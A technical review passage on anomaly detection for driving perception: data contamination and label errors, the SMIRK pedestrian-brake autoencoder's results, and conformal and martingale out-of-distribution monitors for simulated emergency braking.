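Anomalies also distort the description of normal data. In a signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing 2% of the samples with the value 10 raises the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.71. A new sample at 4 would have been four standard deviations from the original mean, but it is only 2.2 from the new one, so a limit of three standard deviations no longer flags it. An autoencoder can have a similar problem if it learns to reconstruct the anomalies in its training data.

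Whether an image counts as contamination depends on which component is trained on it. About 0.2% of SMIRK's development images show the cylinder. These images help the object detector learn what is not a pedestrian. But the team trained the anomaly detector on the training part of the same data, and it learns to treat cylinders as normal unless someone removes those images first.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found across nine data sets that contamination usually makes a detector too cautious, so it misses more anomalies. They also proved that this happens when anomalies tend to score higher than normal data. If anomalies score lower, as the motor's zero-current fault did with the Mahalanobis distance, contamination can raise the false-alarm rate.

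They propose having people label only the highest-scoring samples, perhaps 50, and removing only the confirmed anomalies. Deleting all the suspicious samples without checking them is risky. If all 10,000 samples are normal and engineers delete the top 2%, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the remaining 9,800 flags 98 of those and all 200 deleted ones. The false-alarm rate is then about 3% instead of 1%.

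### When cleaning removes valid cases

SMIRK's internal test data contain 135,139 images with a pedestrian. The pedestrian is at the edge of the image, partly out of view, in only 778 of them, but these images account for 169 of the object detector's 191 misses. If a cleaning step removed them because they look unusual, the measured miss rate would fall from 0.14% to 0.016%, although the detector would be no better. Removing such images from the training data would narrow the nominal envelope, and the anomaly detector might then reject a pedestrian who is just stepping into view.

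In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) measured how often automatic cleaning makes this mistake. Their system, developed at Mercedes-Benz, compares existing labels with the output of an object detector. Where the two disagree, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks whether the label is wrong. The team inserted 758 errors into test images from KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes recorded from a car. The best version removed 696 of the errors, but also 46 valid labels, many for rare or ambiguous objects.

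That makes 94% of the deletions correct. On the original KITTI labels, without inserted errors, the system flagged 71 labels, and only 39 of them (55%) were wrong. Much of the difference is because the altered data contained far more errors to find. A cleaning tool's results on inserted errors can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on a data set that is already fairly clean.

### Label errors in real driving data

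SMIRK's labels come from the simulator, which tracks the position of every pedestrian. People have to draw the boxes on real images, and they overlook objects. A missing label harms training because it teaches the network to treat the object as background.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled all 7,481 KITTI training images. Annotators marked objects with points in three rounds, each time adding those that earlier annotators had missed. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people voted on its class. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts who reviewed 600 of the images estimated that 41.5% of visible objects were missing from the original labels and 11.6% from the new ones. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

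The KITTI figure overstates the carelessness of the original annotators, who had deliberately left some regions unlabelled. It also includes many tiny objects. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on whose class at least 80% of the voters agreed, the errors look quite different:

| Error in the original KITTI labels | All objects | Large, clear objects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% |
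| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

Penquitt and colleagues also tested whether software could find these errors without a complete relabelling. The simplest method lists an object detector's findings that have no matching label and sorts them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, 57% of the listed items were real label errors, and the list contained 62% of all errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Three specialised methods did worse on both data sets, although one of them, MetaDetect, did best on KITTI's large, clear objects. Such a list can save annotators time, but it contains too many false entries to be used for correcting labels automatically.

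The team trained three object detectors once on the old labels and once on the new ones. The table shows the change in average precision, in percentage points, from using the new labels.

| Data set | Tested on the original labels | Tested on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | −36.3 to −44.0 | +27.5 to +34.1 |
| Cityscapes | −0.5 to +0.7 | +0.4 to +1.5 |

The large changes on KITTI mainly show that a network learns the labelling convention. If it has learned to report distant cars, many of these correct detections count as errors under the original labels. The small gain on Cityscapes is probably closer to the benefit of better labels when the convention stays similar. Penquitt and colleagues point out that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels.

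*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, found that low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed. The cheapest method was to ask 11 people only whether a box showed a pedestrian. It worked better to ask separately whether the box showed a real human and what that person was doing, and to collect more answers when people disagreed.

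### When to exclude a test sample

These results suggest that reviewers of flagged test samples should exclude a sample only if it breaks a written requirement that the team set before the test, and should decide without knowing whether the network got it right. SMIRK's requirements are specific enough to illustrate this.

| Test sample | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A road at night | Exclude | The ODD covers only daytime |
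| A pedestrian partly out of view | Keep | Rare, but inside the ODD |
| A pedestrian without a label | Correct the label and keep | The image itself is valid |
| An image damaged when someone copied the file | Replace or exclude | The damage did not come from the vehicle |
| An image distorted by a known camera fault | Keep | The requirements include the effects of known faults |
| A near-copy of a training image | Exclude | It would measure memory, despite its low anomaly score |

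The team should record every exclusion and report the result with and without the excluded samples, to show how much the cleaning changed it. The team can also keep the night images for a separate test of the anomaly detector, which is supposed to flag them.

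## Rejecting unfamiliar camera images in the pedestrian emergency brake

While SMIRK is running, its autoencoder can only prevent braking, not trigger it. The autoencoder checks an image after the object detector has found a pedestrian in it, and if it flags the image as unfamiliar, SMIRK does not brake. Wrongly flagging an image can therefore leave a real pedestrian unprotected.

### From the radar to the brake

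Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres a second, towards a pedestrian standing on the road. When the pedestrian is 78 metres away, the collision is four seconds away, and SMIRK fetches the latest camera image. If the object detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.448, the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds that part of the image. If the copy differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly. Otherwise the rule engine runs its checks, and SMIRK brakes if its combined confidence is high enough.

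In the simulator tests by Borg and colleagues, the recognition steps took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 51.6. A new image arrives every 100 milliseconds, so SMIRK met its deadline. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 1 metre during the longest processing time.

The rule engine rejects pedestrians in mid-air, and it could also use the radar distance to reject boxes that are too tall to be a person. With SMIRK's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 38 pixels high at 40 metres, so a box 120 pixels high at that distance would mean a person 5.4 metres tall. This rule would need no training data. A traffic cone of ordinary size standing on the road would break neither rule, so SMIRK needs the autoencoder to reject it. The model tests compare the object detector with and without the autoencoder, so they do not measure the rule engine's contribution.

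### How the autoencoder scores an image

The autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the image through three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across it to pick out patterns such as edges. Another layer reduces the result to 1,024 numbers, called latent variables. The decoder uses three deconvolutional layers to turn these numbers back into an image. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the copies of the training images as close to the originals as possible.

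The 1,024 numbers are too few to store every pixel. Borg and colleagues report a compression of 96.66%, which implies an input of about 30,700 numbers, or 10,200 colour pixels. To rebuild an image from so few numbers, the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, such as the usual arrangement of a head, arms and legs. Its reconstruction should be less accurate when an image lacks these regularities.

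The anomaly score is the mean squared error between the original values x and the rebuilt values x̂:

score = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_N − x̂_N)²] / N

SMIRK rejects the object if the score exceeds 0.004. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical error of √0.004, or about 6% of the full range.

A low score does not prove that an image is familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns that a powerful autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs accurately. The autoencoder's score is therefore not a calibrated probability that the input is abnormal. A smooth, single-coloured object may be especially easy to rebuild because it contains little detail.

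### Choosing the pixels and the threshold

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the scores for pedestrians and geometric shapes were too similar to tell them apart.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an object fills 1% of the image and the autoencoder's error is 0.001 on the background, 0.002 on a pedestrian and 0.05 on a cone. The score for the whole image is then 0.0010 with the pedestrian and 0.0015 with the cone, a difference that ordinary variation in the background could hide. If the autoencoder receives only the object, the scores are 0.002 and 0.05.

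The team then tried three ways of cutting out the object. One took a square around the centre of the detected box, and another padded the box with grey pixels to make it square. The third, which worked best, stretched the contents of the box to a fixed shape. The disadvantage is that the autoencoder now depends on the object detector to find the object and place the box correctly.

The team set the threshold at roughly the value where the autoencoder rejects as many validation images as there are outliers among them. The outliers were cylinders, which make up 0.23% of the development data, so the 27,843 validation images should contain about 64 of them, probably from only four or so video sequences. Under this rule, the autoencoder rejects one pedestrian for each cylinder it accepts. Such thresholds are usually set by choosing a false-alarm rate on normal data alone, but SMIRK's depends on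 examples of one particular anomaly and may not suit others.

### What the autoencoder gained and cost

A false positive in these tests is a detection whose box does not match a pedestrian. A detected box counts as a match if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Each cell below gives the figure without the autoencoder, followed by the figure with it.

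| Measure | Limit | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |
| Share of partly hidden pedestrians found | None | 78% → 76% | 84% → 78% |

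In 105,588 images from the internal test data, the autoencoder cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 by rejecting every cone and sphere that the object detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining 13 were real pedestrians with badly placed bounding boxes, so braking would have been correct. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false positives.

The autoencoder increased misses within 50 metres only slightly, from 173 to 193 in 61,845 images. But across all distances, 16 of the 21 correctly detected pedestrians it rejected were partly outside the image, where early detection is particularly valuable.

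On the independent verification data, the autoencoder again rejected all the geometric shapes, and false positives within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23 in 158,066 images. But misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 in 92,592 images because the autoencoder rejected 2,762 correct detections. Of these, 2,546 (92%) showed the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. The autoencoder had been trained on three figures in casual or business clothes, so his appearance may have been unfamiliar.

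Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but two details count against this:

- The 7% limit on misses applies to all pedestrians together. Each of the three figures appears in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of his. Another requirement calls for SMIRK to recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance.
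- The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. The 2.3% on the verification data meets only the looser limit. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have met both.

The share of rejections that were correct also differed greatly between the two data sets. Within 80 metres, 431 of the 451 detections that the autoencoder rejected in the internal test data were false positives, or 96%. In the verification data, 307 of 3,069 rejected detections were false positives, or 10%. One unfamiliar figure caused most of the drop. The base rate cannot explain it, because pedestrians appear in about 97% of the images in both sets.

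### When a flag keeps the brake off

SMIRK's hazard analysis explains why the team accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false positives. It rates a missed pedestrian as more severe than unnecessary full braking, but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. Unnecessary full braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

This reasoning depends on an attentive driver. SMIRK is a driver-assistance system, so if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the driver is in the same position as in a car without SMIRK, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A driverless car would have nobody to brake, so it would need another response to an unfamiliar object, such as slowing down gently.

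Once SMIRK rejects an object, the object stays rejected whatever later images show, so a false alarm about a pedestrian is never corrected. Suppose the autoencoder wrongly rejects 1% of pedestrian images and wrongly accepts 5% of cone images, with errors independent from one image to the next. If SMIRK rechecked a rejected object in every image, it would make 40 checks in four seconds and have an 87% chance of accepting a cone at least once. However, a wrongly rejected pedestrian would very probably pass the next check, after the car had moved 1.9 metres.

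Under SMIRK's rule, the first check of an object determines whether the car brakes for it. The car brakes for only 5% of cones, but it fails to brake for 1% of pedestrians. Errors in neighbouring images tend to be similar, so the real difference would be smaller. The rule also requires SMIRK to identify the same object from one image to the next. That is easy in an ODD with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. On a busy street, a tracking error could transfer the rejection from a cone to a person walking past it.

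The second choice is to switch the autoencoder off for objects within 10 metres, where its scores did not reliably separate cylinders from pedestrians. The team attributes this to a shortage of close-up training images. Image resolution may also matter. A person at 80 metres is about 19 pixels high, so the stretched image is blurred and easy to rebuild. At 10 metres, the same person is about 150 pixels high, and the extra detail could raise the error even for a familiar figure. This would fit the verification data, in which every correct detection that the autoencoder rejected was within 50 metres.

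The team also considered cut-offs of 20 and 30 metres. The 30-metre cut-off gave better separation but would have made the check unavailable more often. With the 10-metre limit, an object that the radar tracks from far away is normally first checked while the autoencoder is still on. The autoencoder is off within 10 metres, which matters for objects that appear suddenly and at closing speeds below 9 km/h, where the four-second limit corresponds to less than 10 metres.

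### The complete brake in the simulator

Borg and colleagues also tested whether the whole system braked at the right moment. They defined 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape, varying factors such as distance, speed and starting position. Testing every combination would have required 2,430 pedestrian scenarios and 324 shape scenarios. They chose the smaller sets so that every pair of values from different factors occurred together at least once.

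SMIRK started braking at the first possible image in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and prevented 23 collisions. The other two happened because the car had too little distance to stop, not because SMIRK wrongly rejected an image. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hit the pedestrian with almost no reduction in speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second.

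SMIRK did not brake for any of the 13 shapes. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings, and SMIRK passed again. Even if the 26 tests with shapes were independent, they would rule out only false-braking rates above 11%, with 95% confidence. The construction worker appears in four of the original scenarios. If SMIRK rejected him at the first check in 9% of encounters, it would still have a 47% chance of passing all four and their four repetitions.

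The team's log of known errors lists the weak results for partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and close-up objects. The simulator also limited the tests, because it gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and all the shapes another, simpler one. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes contained almost nothing except what the team had put there, so the autoencoder never had to process a bush, a road sign or a person pushing a bicycle. The maintainers of *SMIRK*, the public version of the software from the Swedish research institute RISE, prohibit its use in real vehicles.

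Adding cones and spheres to the cylinders in the object detector's training data might have been a simpler way to prevent many of the false positives that the autoencoder later removed. An anomaly detector is more useful for objects that nobody thought to include in the training data, and five simple shapes are a weak test of how well it handles them.

### Results on real road images

SMIRK's figures date from 2022, and later studies give little reason to expect similar results on real roads. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) reviewed several years of anomaly detection experiments, including SMIRK, whose detector he designed. Detectors worked very well on small images with a clear difference between normal and unfamiliar data. On realistic road images, the scores of the two groups became increasingly similar. Methods often did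 not transfer without considerable tuning, which engineers have to repeat for each new version of the monitored network.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a network's output a vehicle could still use after rejecting the doubtful parts. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel. They used a Mahalanobis distance, calculated from each network's outputs, as the anomaly score, and rejected pixels until the remaining error, one minus the overlap between predicted and correct areas, was at most 15%.

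| Test images | Share of pixels still usable |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 98% to 99% |
| KITTI-360 validation images, from Karlsruhe | 46% to 93% |
| BDD100K, from the United States and Israel | Below 1% |

These are best-case figures, because the team varied the threshold separately for each image, which a moving car could not do. The cameras and labelling also differed between the data sets, so location alone does not explain the decline. Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger and that the vehicle should proceed with caution, but SMIRK does nothing after a rejection.

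Neither study gives a figure for autoencoders on real roads. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They compared autoencoders they had trained on Cityscapes with vision foundation models, large networks that other teams had trained on far more varied images. For both types of network, a separate statistical model learned which internal features were normal. They set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images, and the table shows how many unfamiliar images each type of detector still accepted at its best setting.

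| Unfamiliar images | Best autoencoder | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road (Lost and Found) | 56% | 16% |
| Artificial rain | 81% | 0% |

The comparison is an inexact test of SMIRK's method, because Keser and colleagues used the autoencoders' compressed features instead of the reconstruction error and processed whole images instead of cut-out objects. Their results still suggest that an autoencoder trained only on one set of street scenes learns too little about them to recognise what is unusual.

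Grounding DINO, the best foundation model on artificial rain, still accepted at least 34% of images of real rain. Unlike the real images, the artificial ones showed drops on the lens. The larger version of the model processed about 16 images a second on a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller version about 27. A vehicle's computer would also have to run the monitored network.

Filtering by familiarity can also greatly reduce the function's availability. Keser and colleagues ran a network trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India and kept only the most familiar quarter of the images. The network's average overlap score rose from 43.6% to 49.4%, but a vehicle using this filter would have to do without the function in three out of four images.

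Even the data sets of real anomalies have flaws. *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of anomaly detectors for driving, criticises Lost and Found for its lack of variety in roads. Two other widely used sets, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, contain only images with anomalies, so they alone cannot show how often a detector would raise false alarms in normal driving.

Some newer designs reconstruct an image's features instead of its pixels. In *MaRS* (2026), a foundation model turns the image into a list of features, and an autoencoder learns to rebuild the features of normal images. The detector scores the remaining error with a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to errors that are rare on normal data, whereas SMIRK's mean squared error weights every pixel equally. Chen and Wang (2025) also preferred features to raw images in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection*, a master's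 thesis with Volvo Cars. They took the features from the hidden layers of the monitored object detector and tested their monitor only in a simulator.

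## Deciding over several frames in simulated emergency braking

SMIRK decides from a single camera image whether to brake for an object. A monitor that ran throughout a drive would raise too many false alarms if it also relied on single images. If it flagged 1% of normal images and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a seven-second approach at 20 images a second would be 76% (1 − 0.99^140).

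Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore combined many pieces of evidence before raising an alarm. They extended the method and corrected part of its theory in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022).

The main test simulates emergency braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and another controls the brake. The moving car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h and should stop 1 to 3 metres short of the stopped car. CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images cover only 0 to 20. In one test drive, where the rain affected the images but not the road's grip, the setting passed 20 after two seconds, the error in the estimated distance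 grew to almost 9 metres, and the car crashed.

### Two learned scores

A variational autoencoder (VAE) differs from SMIRK's plain autoencoder in that its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable instead of a single value. The decoder rebuilds the image x from latent values z drawn at random from these bell curves, so the same image gives a slightly different copy each time. Training maximises

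E[log p(x | z)] − D_KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)].

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second penalises the encoder's bell curves, q(z | x), for differing from a standard bell curve, p(z). The anomaly score is again the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

Deep support vector data description (SVDD) does not rebuild the image. A network φ turns each image into a point, and training pulls the points of normal images towards a fixed centre c by minimising

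(1/m) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖².

Here m is the number of training images, W stands for the network's weights, and λ controls the penalty on large weights. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². A network that mapped every image to c would reduce every distance to zero but could not detect anomalies. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the constants that layers normally add to their outputs, avoid activation functions with a limited range, and, before this training begins, set c to the network's average output.

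Neither score requires the vehicle to store the training images. When Cai and Koutsoukos instead compared each new image with its nearest neighbours among the 8,160 training images, one comparison took about two seconds.

### From a score to a p-value

Conformal anomaly detection turns any such score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of normal images that look at least as strange as the new one. The version for live use, inductive conformal anomaly detection, has five steps:

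1. Engineers shuffle the normal images and divide them into a training set and a calibration set. The emergency brake has 8,160 training images and 2,040 calibration images.
2. They train the VAE or SVDD network on the training set only.
3. They compute and store the scores of the n calibration images.
4. For each new image, the detector counts the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new score and computes p = (count + 1) / (n + 1).
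5. It flags the image if p is below a chosen limit ε.

If 19 of the 2,040 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 20/2,041, or about 0.01.

The added 1 counts the new image. If that image is normal, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability that p falls below ε is therefore at most ε, as *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) also shows. This bound holds for any scoring method, so a poor one lowers the detection rate without raising the false-alarm rate.

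*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. Cai and Koutsoukos had 127 calibration images in their second experiment, which makes the minimum 0.8%. A detector that flags only p-values below 0.5% would never flag anything in that case.

The formula in both papers by Cai and Koutsoukos leaves out the added 1s, so p is zero whenever an image scores higher than the whole calibration set. The next step divides by a power of p, which is impossible when p is zero. The brake's normal test drives contain about 15,000 images, and around seven of them should give a p of zero, so the software probably handles these cases differently from the printed formula.

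### Multiplying the evidence

A martingale test treats each frame's p-value, p, as the result of a bet against the claim that the data are normal. The detector starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5 × p^(−0.5) for each frame.

| p-value | Factor for one frame | Capital after four such frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 625 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
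| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The bet is fair because the factor averages 1 if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Capital can then grow large only by chance. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*). If the monitor raises an alarm at a capital of 100, the chance of an alarm on normal data is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The four frames at p = 0.01 easily exceed that threshold, and three would have been enough, since they bring the capital to 125.

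The bet is one of a family, εp^(ε−1), in which ε now controls how aggressive the bet is. Cai and Koutsoukos average the capital over all values of ε between 0 and 1, which saves them from choosing one:

M = ∫₀¹ [εp₁^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)] dε.

### Why video frames break the guarantee

The guarantee for a single image assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Shuffled images from many drives meet this condition, but consecutive video frames do not, because an unusual object stays in view for many frames. At 97 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car moves only 1.35 metres between frames.

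If a harmless road sign gives p = 0.01 in ten almost identical frames, the capital rises to 5^10, or nearly ten million, just as it would after ten independent observations with that p-value. A single unusual scene is enough to cause this, and 1% of normal scenes are that unusual. In one normal test drive, a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed badly raised the capital for a while.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the capital would keep growing on normal video. For the SVDD detector they use only the last N frames, and they assume that frames within this short window differ only by random noise. That would make the frames exchangeable with each other, but not with the calibration images, which come from many different scenes. The 2022 version uses a window long enough for the average correlation between scores to fall below 0.1, which for the brake means at least ten frames. A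 longer window lowers the average by including frames that are further apart, but neighbouring frames remain just as similar.

Overlap between consecutive scores can cause many false alarms. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested a similar mixture of bets on simulated forecast errors, with a threshold that should produce false alarms in at most about 3 of 60 runs. With independent data, 2 or 3 runs had a false alarm. When consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 data points, 58 or 59 runs did, although nothing had changed. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee when the scoring model was exactly right.

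A car has less time to wait for independent data. If the brake used only every tenth frame, it would receive two p-values a second. Collecting four could take two seconds, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 54 metres. Even frames half a second apart may not be independent, because they may show the same sign.

### Several copies of one image

The VAE detector gets its p-values from a single image instead of a window. It draws N sets of latent values, decodes each into a copy of the image, and computes a p-value from each copy's error. It then combines the N p-values into a capital M for that image.

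The 2020 paper argued that these p-values are independent and evenly distributed for normal images. The 2022 version withdraws this claim because all the copies depend on the same input and do not come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Drawing several copies reduces the noise that one random draw adds to the score, but it adds no evidence about the scene, because if the VAE cannot reconstruct a sign, the sign will probably be wrong in all ten copies.

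To combine images over time, the VAE detector keeps a cumulative sum, a technique known as CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold τ. With the published settings δ = 6 and τ = 156, an image with log M = 30 adds 24 to S. Seven such images in a row raise an alarm, while images with log M below 6 bring S back towards zero. Ville's inequality does not apply to this sum, so engineers have to find δ and τ by experiment.

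### How far the car travels before the alarm

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the brake in 108 normal drives and 92 in which the rain setting rose above 20. Detection delay is the time from the start of an anomaly to the first alarm, measured here in frames after the rain setting passed 20. The table gives the 2022 results for detector settings that produced no false alarms and no misses.

| Detector | Average delay | Distance at a constant 97 km/h | Median computing time per image |
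|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 copies | 19.8 frames | 27 m | 15 ms |
| VAE, 10 copies | 18.7 frames | 25 m | 31 ms |
| VAE, 20 copies | 18.5 frames | 25 m | 65 ms |
| SVDD, 10-frame window | 17.8 frames | 24 m | 2.4 ms |
| SVDD, 20-frame window | 13.3 frames | 18 m | 2.3 ms |

SVDD is faster in both respects. Even on a desktop computer with a graphics card, the VAE with 20 copies takes longer than the 50 milliseconds between camera images, although the paper describes all the running times as much shorter than that interval. The distance network itself takes about 4 milliseconds.

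The car is normally already braking when the rain gets heavier, so the distances in the table are upper estimates. In the published normal drive, it slowed from 97 km/h to a stop over 96 metres in seven seconds, which implies steady braking at about 3.8 m/s². If the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds, the car would be travelling at 70 km/h and would cover about 16 metres in the next 18.7 frames. It would then have 35 metres left and would need about 16 metres to stop with hard braking at 8 m/s². The alarm would come in time if the distance network's errors had not yet affected the controller much.

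Part of the delay is also harmless, because a rain setting just above 20 barely affected the distance estimate. The setting rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so 18.7 frames after passing 20 it was between about 22 and 29.

The false-alarm results are weaker than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave short delays and few false alarms, apparently on the same 200 drives. The normal drives also total only about 13 minutes. Even if the settings had been chosen on separate drives, seeing no false alarms in that time would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 14 an hour.

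Slightly lower thresholds produced some false alarms, which show how badly the theoretical guarantee fails. One SVDD detector with a 15-frame window used a threshold of 13, apparently for the natural logarithm of the capital, or a capital of about 440,000. If the guarantee had applied to each window, the roughly 15,000 normal windows should have produced at most 0.03 false alarms on average, but two of the 108 drives had one.

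The 2022 paper also tested using a saliency map to weight each pixel by its influence on the distance network, so that irrelevant details would not raise alarms. False alarms stayed about as rare, but the delay of the VAE with 10 copies rose from 18.7 to 23.4 frames. According to the paper, the later alarm is more consistent with the distance error, which was still small when the rain setting passed 20.

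### Painted lines and real roads

In the second experiment, a single network converts camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Black lines painted on the simulated road can cause the network to steer the car off its path. The detectors flagged all 105 drives with such lines, of which 69 ended in a crash. The other 36 alarms occurred on an unfamiliar road, which the network drove without crashing. The paper plots one drive without painted lines and gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment.

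The third experiment uses real images from Ford's seasonal driving data set, recorded at seven frames a second. A network estimates how much the car's heading changes. The normal images show a cloudy motorway route, including bridges, and the unfamiliar ones show a sunny residential area. Across 50 normal and 50 unfamiliar sequences of 20 seconds each, no tested setting gave a false alarm, and the main comparison had one miss. Without saliency maps, the detection delay was 10 to 14 frames, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 to 27 metres. This is an easier test than slowly increasing rain, because weather and surroundings changed together and the unfamiliar sequences were unfamiliar from the start.

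Kaur and colleagues obtained far worse results with the VAE method in CARLA. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored between 0.51 and 0.53 for fog, snow and night, while their own detector, CODiT, scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The comparison suggests that the original results depend heavily on the set-up, but it does not refute them, because Kaur and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, had only 20 drives for training, and added the weather to the images with separate software.

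The study also includes a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same normal picture, an anomaly that no score for single images can detect. CODiT examines clips of 16 frames. Its network learns to recognise whether a normal clip has been speeded up, shuffled or reversed, and large errors in this task indicate unfamiliar motion. Comparing each image with the previous one would be enough to detect an exact freeze. CODiT is more useful for detecting a skid, in which individual frames can look normal.

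Kaur and colleagues take only one calibration clip from each drive so that the clips are independent. With 13 calibration drives, a single p-value cannot fall below 1/14, or about 7%, so they combine 20 p-values, though all 20 still depend on the same 13 drives. The paper's false-alarm bound also covers only one clip at a time, because a guarantee for a whole sequence would require a new calibration set for every clip.

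### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has solved part of this problem. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate exactly how reusing a calibration set makes the p-values dependent. With n calibration scores, a new score can fall into n + 1 positions, below, between or above them. If position j has already occurred N_j times among the previous t − 1 images, the probability that the next normal image falls there is

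(1 + N_j) / (n + t).

With 127 calibration images, the first normal image has a 1/128, or 0.8%, chance of scoring higher than all of them. If three of the first ten normal images have scored that high, the chance for the eleventh rises to 4/138, or 2.9%, because the calibration set probably happened to contain no high scores. Betting with these probabilities keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid for the whole run.

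During a long normal drive, a detector that keeps betting gradually loses its capital. With the bet 0.5 × p^(−0.5), the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.19 per normal frame. After 4,000 normal frames, or 200 seconds at the brake's frame rate, the detector would need about 480 frames at p = 0.01, instead of three, to reach a capital of 100. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this by calculating the capital anew for each image or window, but they give up the guarantee for the whole drive. Liu and colleagues keep the guarantee by dividing the starting capital among many bettors that begin at different times, so the one that starts just after the change has not lost anything yet. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, their detector was two to five times faster than earlier ones.

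Both methods still assume independent normal data, so neither can be used directly on consecutive frames. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that a martingale test does not need independence if each bet is fair given everything observed so far. For example, a monitor could predict a range that should contain the next measurement 90% of the time, and bet against the 90% figure. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) likewise tests a model's predictions of what happens next. The difficulty is then finding a model that predicts normal drives accurately, since its errors would also raise alarms.

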